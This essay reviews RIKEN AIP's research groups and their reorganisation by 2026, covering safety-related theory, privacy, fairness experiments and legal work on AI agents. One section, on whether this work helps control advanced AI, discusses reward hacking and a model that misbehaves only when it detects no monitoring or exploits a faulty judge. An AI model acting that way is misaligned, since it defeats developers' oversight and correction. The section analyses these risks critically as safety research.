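In his message in the April 2026 pamphlet, Sugiyama ties safety to the work of his Mathematical group. RIKEN AIP's reasoning, given in its description of the group, is that researchers only partly understand how foundation models learn and cannot make the models reliable without that understanding. On this view, safety follows from good theory. Neither text defines safety or names a danger.

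His slides from the following month are more specific, listing new research topics for the Mathematical group, including defence against attacks, guarantees of fairness and the stable operation of large systems in which many different models work together. For robots, he proposes limits on what actions a machine can generate and security designs based on threat analysis. He also tells the funder, with unusual directness for such a presentation, that design principles for safe and secure robots are still immature.

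Arai's AI Safety and Reliability Unit uses "safety" in a narrower sense. Its entry in the pamphlet lists two concerns, privacy and fairness. Both involve harms to people whose data a system uses or whose cases it decides, and these harms occur when the system works as its owner intended. Elsewhere, "AI safety" often refers to systems that act against their developers' intentions, so the unit's name could mislead a foreign reader.

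The word "safety" does not appear in Khan's entry. He wants systems that learn continually and whose workings are transparent and understandable. Transparency would make a system easier to check, but continual learning makes checking harder, because a model that keeps adapting may behave differently a month after its pre-release test.

The pamphlet and the May 2026 slides don't mention the possibility that advanced AI could escape human control. They also don't mention Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the Information Committee had wanted AIP to help. RIKEN AIP's *Current Activities* (2026), which covers July 2025 to March 2026, lists no event with the institute, but it records 103 seminars by young researchers on trustworthy machine learning since 2022. Brochures and slides for a ministry are weak evidence about what researchers privately think or whether the two bodies have informal contacts.

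### Whether this work helps to control advanced AI

The argument that Sugiyama's research bears on AI safety starts with the gap between training and use. LessWrong's *distributional shifts*, a page on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, notes that people have used this framework extensively to discuss safety. They have applied it particularly to inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the goal its developers trained it for. A system that behaves well in tests and badly after release is an extreme example of such a gap, and Sugiyama has studied the mathematics of milder ones for two decades.

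Reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, is a more direct link. An outdated reward model is one cause. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), which Sugiyama again co-authored, proposed another remedy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on mistakes by the automatic checkers that developers use to train models, cites that paper and another from his team on learning from unreliable checkers. Training with unreliable feedback will become more common as models take on work that people cannot easily check, and weak supervision is the theory of how to train models this way.

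The main objection is that these methods assume the hardest part of the problem is already solved. Importance weighting needs training examples that resemble the conditions of use. If a model misbehaves only when it detects no monitoring, the developer has no examples of that situation to weight, and the model has an incentive to avoid producing any. Theories of missing and wrong labels usually treat the errors as fixed, but a capable model trained against a faulty judge will look for the judge's mistakes and exploit them, making the errors worse where they matter. All these methods also reduce average error, which doesn't rule out a single event in which people lose control of a model.

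The objection is right about deception, because these methods would not reveal a model that hides its aims, and better estimates of average error would not help. The work is useful now for faulty rewards, because developers train models this way every day and the failures are common enough to measure. But the reward-hacking paper warns that its theory covers only certain kinds of hacking, and that users who rely too much on the method may miss the others.

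## The group on ethics, law and social impact, 2016 to 2026

Arai's unit, which focused on privacy and fairness, was part of a much wider programme until March 2026. MEXT wanted AIP to clarify the ethics of relations between people and AI, and to study what laws would help society use the technology. The Society group was responsible for this work. In 2024, Sugiyama listed ethical guidelines, standards for fairness and reliability, and a new model for managing personal data among AIP's priorities.

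The fullest account of the group's work is its director's report on the decade, *社会における人工知能研究グループ研究成果* (Hasida, 2026), which he presented to the Information Committee in May 2026, about six weeks after the group ended. He described the goal of its six or seven teams as a basis for people and AI to live together in the long term, covering technology, ethics, economics, institutions and culture.

### The teams

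RIKEN AIP (2021) listed seven teams for the group in its April pamphlet. The August 2023 and July 2025 editions both list the same six of these teams, all but Shoko Suzuki's.

| Team | Head | Subject | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ethics and Society | Shoko Suzuki | An ethics for people and machines that develop together | Gone by August 2023 |
| AI Utilization in Society and Legal System | Hiroshi Nakagawa | AI ethics, privacy law, personal data after death | Closed in 2026 |
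| Science, Technology and Society | Osamu Sakura | How culture shapes views of AI, especially in East Asia | Closed in 2026 |
| Decentralized Big Data | Koiti Hasida | Personal data, and documents that people and AI can both understand | Closed in 2026 |
| Business and Economic Information Fusion Analysis | Takahiro Hoshino | Combining company data with official statistics | Moved to the Mathematical group |
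| AI Safety and Reliability Unit | Hiromi Arai | Transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy | Moved to the Mathematical group |
| AI Security and Privacy | Jun Sakuma | Data leaks and attacks on AI systems | Moved to the Physical group |

Sugiyama's charts divide AIP's staff by job type, not by group, so the number of teams is the best guide to the group's size. The group had 13% of AIP's teams in both 2018 and 2025, and received none of the eleven teams that AIP added between 2022 and 2025.

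The group also became more technical. Sugiyama told the Information Committee in 2024 that AIP had moved technical teams into the group to put the group's analysis into practice. Once Suzuki's team was gone, only Nakagawa's and Sakura's teams worked mainly on ethics, law or culture.

### The Personal Life Repository

Hasida's main project was the Personal Life Repository (PLR), a data store that each person controls alone. It lets people hold their own records and decide who can see them, which a school, hospital or shop would normally do. Hasida argues that this makes the data more useful as well as better protected, because people may use their own data for private purposes without restriction.

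The education bureau of Saitama Prefecture, next to Tokyo, used PLR from fiscal 2020 to 2023. Students entered their extracurricular activities in the PLR app. Their teachers could see the entries through a shared channel and used them to write school reports and letters of recommendation.

Four years of routine use by a public body is more than most research software achieves. But neither Hasida nor Sugiyama gives the number of schools or students, explains why the use ended in March 2024 or mentions a replacement. Students probably also had less control in practice than they were meant to have. A student who needs a recommendation can hardly refuse the teacher access, and once the teacher has copied an activity into a school report, the student can't withdraw it.

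Hasida's team also developed "graph documents", in which labelled links between short statements show how they relate, for example that one is the reason for another. In a test, about 100 first-year high school students used them for group discussions in ordinary Japanese lessons. Sugiyama reported that the students' critical thinking improved and that their teachers had no extra work. Hasida also claims that the method improves critical thinking more than other ways of learning, and that the benefit remains when students use AI. That would be valuable if true, since many teachers worry that AI does students' thinking for them, but his report gives no measurements to support it.

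### The Cabinet Office's AI principles

The Cabinet Office published its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in 2019. According to Hasida, Nakagawa wrote part of them, as well as part of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of guidelines from the engineering body IEEE. Neither Hasida nor Sugiyama says which parts he wrote. Nakagawa's team studied privacy, accountability and how to explain AI decisions, so the principles on those subjects are the most likely to contain his work, but this is a guess.

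Sugiyama also credits the group with proposals to the G20 and the OECD, but he names no resulting change in the final text. The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, and the G20, chaired by Japan, based its own on them the following month. Any influence on the G20's wording therefore probably had to come through the OECD.

The Japanese and OECD principles share themes, including privacy, fairness and transparency, but most AI guidelines of the time shared them too, so the resemblance is poor evidence of who influenced whom. AIP can fairly claim that one of its members co-wrote Japan's principles and that it took part in the international discussions, but not that it had a traceable effect on their outcome.

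### Experiments on fairness and false information

Arai's unit produced the group's best-known experiments on people. One of them, which Yang and colleagues presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2024, uses a fair AI model to correct people's biases. The system models how a person makes decisions, compares that model with one trained to decide fairly, and shows the person the difference. Someone who screens job applicants might learn, for instance, that they rely too much on gender.

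Sugiyama describes this as a way to correct human bias by showing people a fair standard before they decide. Hasida more cautiously says that the feedback encourages fairer decisions. Neither gives the number of participants or the size of the effect, so their summaries don't show which description is right. A lasting correction would also have to continue after the AI stopped giving advice.

Choosing a standard of fairness is a harder problem. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for 80 jobs, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Under demographic parity, a common standard that requires equal selection rates, the employer hires 40 men and 40 women. At least ten qualified men then miss out, and at least ten unqualified women get jobs. An employer who wanted equal error rates would choose differently, so an AI teacher built on one standard would train people to violate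 the other. Hasida's own report uses both standards. It describes work by Sakuma's team on making the most accurate predictions possible under demographic parity, but it illustrates unfairness with COMPAS, an American system for predicting reoffending that wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones.

An experiment by Tanaka and colleagues, presented at CHI in 2023, has a clearer result. The researchers identified which false claims each participant believed, then recorded which links participants clicked in a random mix of false stories, corrections and ordinary news. Sugiyama reports that 43% tended to avoid corrections of claims they believed. This limits what fact-checking websites can do, because they can't change the minds of people who don't open their pages. The researchers also found that avoiding corrections was associated with scores on a test of receptivity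 to meaningless statements.

The unit also worked on "fairwashing", in which a company makes an unfair model look fair by publishing a misleading explanation of it. Hasida's example is a model that predicts income and relies heavily on gender. Its owner explains it with a short list of rules in which gender hardly matters. The rules may match most of the model's predictions and still hide the discrimination. A law that only requires companies to explain their models would therefore leave them free to choose a flattering explanation.

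### Official statistics and accountants' jobs

Hoshino's team had the group's clearest effect on government, through work on spending statistics that had little to do with AI ethics. Japan's official survey of household spending covers just under 700 people who live alone, too few for detailed figures. The team worked with the government's statisticians to add a separate panel of about 2,400. Because the panel did not represent the population well, they weighted its members based on how likely people with their characteristics were to be in it. This method is closely related to the importance weighting that Sugiyama studies. The resulting figures are used in the Cabinet's monthly economic report.

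Hoshino's team also worked with the accountants' professional association between 2018 and 2022 to study AI's effect on accountants. After predictions that AI would replace accountants, the number of people taking the qualifying exam had fallen sharply, even though firms were short of staff. The team divided auditing into ten tasks and had accountants estimate the chance that AI could take over each one. It also surveyed 600 accountants about their pay, hours and promotion criteria.

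The 101 senior auditors put the chance within ten years at 71% for routine procedures, 17% for judging the most important matters in an audit and 10% for dealing with clients. Judging important matters counted most towards promotion and routine procedures least. The team concluded that AI could raise productivity by about 40% and that, even after 30 years, most of the work would be much safer than earlier studies had predicted.

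That conclusion now looks too reassuring. Accountants have an obvious reason to think their judgement is hard to replace, and the study ended just as ChatGPT appeared. The finding about promotion may stay valid longer than the percentages, because it describes what firms valued instead of predicting what AI would be able to do.

### Hasida on personal AI

Hasida expects that within ten years everyone will have a personal AI, an agent that works for one person and uses the data in that person's own store. People would tell it what they want, and it would find and use the right service for them. For example, a health company could offer advice to "fast eaters who want better digestion", and personal AIs would match the offer to users who fit.

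He considers this inevitable for two reasons. Agents make services much easier to use, which raises the providers' income. European law also gives people rights over their data, and because companies outside Europe often adopt European rules, he thinks the law will force agents everywhere to be personal.

Hasida's plan for governing AI follows from this. AI systems would send records of what they do to their users, who could have their personal AIs or outside experts check the records, so that people other than the developers could find problems. Hasida has worked to put this into ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on record-keeping by AI systems that he expects to support the EU's AI Act. He also predicts the end of the "attention economy", in which companies compete to keep people looking at screens.

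Giving users the records is a good idea because it lets people outside the company investigate a failure. But few users would understand the records, so the benefit depends on independent experts with the time and money to study them. Hasida also says the standard makes this compulsory, which is too strong. Under EU law, a company can follow a harmonised standard to show that it meets the legal requirements, but it can also show this in another way.

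The prediction about personal AI is the weakest part. Everyone may well have an agent in ten years, but large companies could supply those agents and keep the data on their own computers. A legal right to a copy of one's data does not prevent this. PLR's own record also gives reason for doubt, since the one public body that Hasida names as a user stopped using it after four years.

### Nakagawa on liability and legal personhood

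Nakagawa approached the control of AI agents through the law. In Hasida's account, he begins with the objection that an AI can't be a legal person because it lacks something essential, such as consciousness, feelings or free will. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum answered in 1992 that if an AI behaved as though it had these things, nobody would have firm grounds for denying it. Nakagawa also rejects refusing AI any legal standing just to avoid difficult questions about what its owner can be said to know.

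Following his fellow legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, he favours small legal experiments with new forms of liability, but he does not conclude that AI should have full legal personhood. Japan already has a model for such experiments in its special zones, where the government has relaxed selected rules since 2003.

Nakagawa describes three ways to treat an agent that acts for someone:

- **A simple tool.** The user gives detailed orders and pays for any loss.
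- **An insured tool.** The agent makes its own decisions, and the user buys insurance against the harm it might do to the user or to others.
- **A corporate AI.** The agent has money of its own and some legal personality, and it pays for losses itself.

He sees large advantages in the corporate version, because users would be free to delegate more and the agent could quickly repay them for any loss. He also admits a problem with insurance, which is that when an agent does something its user didn't want, it may be very hard to tell whether the user gave poor instructions or the software misunderstood good ones.

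The main objection to corporate AI is that it could protect owners at the expense of victims. If an agent with 1 million yen causes 10 million yen of damage, the victim is left 9 million short and the owner loses nothing more. Owners would then have less reason to supervise their agents. Requiring minimum assets or insurance would help, but the insurance would then provide most of the compensation and the legal personality would add little. Nakagawa's scheme also concentrates on the user and the agent, although the developer is often in the best position to prevent the harm.

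### How the group ended

Sugiyama's 2024 plan to share safety, ethics and law among all three new groups comes closest to an official reason. The Information Committee likewise expected AIP to deal with ethical and social problems alongside its three research directions rather than as a fourth direction.

In its July 2025 pamphlet, RIKEN AIP still listed research on ethical, legal and social issues as one of its tasks, and Sugiyama promised to keep working on fairness, safety, legal systems and governance. In the introduction to its new pamphlet in April 2026, the centre mentioned only trustworthy AI, science and the real world.

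The technical teams seem to have absorbed part of the work. Sakuma and Hoshino kept their teams and their subjects, and Arai still studies fairness and privacy. Ayumi Igarashi's team in the Mathematical group works on the fair division of resources and fair AI systems, and Yanaka's team draws on the humanities to explain language models. Hoshino's statistical work arguably fits better beside Sugiyama's theoretical work than it did in a group on ethics.

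But AIP has absorbed only the questions that researchers can turn into algorithms or experiments. No team in the new pamphlet gives law, liability or AI governance as its subject. Even Arai's entry, which in 2025 included accountability and work with the social sciences and humanities, no longer included either by 2026. Retirements or expiring contracts might explain why Hasida's, Nakagawa's and Sakura's teams closed, but not why AIP left their subjects without a successor.

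The decline had also started before the reorganisation. RIKEN AIP's activity report for the group's last nine months lists only five items under ethical, legal and social issues. The main one is a lecture by Ueda on earthquakes and tsunamis, and another is a talk at a heart disease conference. The most relevant is a visit by AI policy officials from seven developing countries, who came to exchange views on 19 March 2026, less than two weeks before the group closed.
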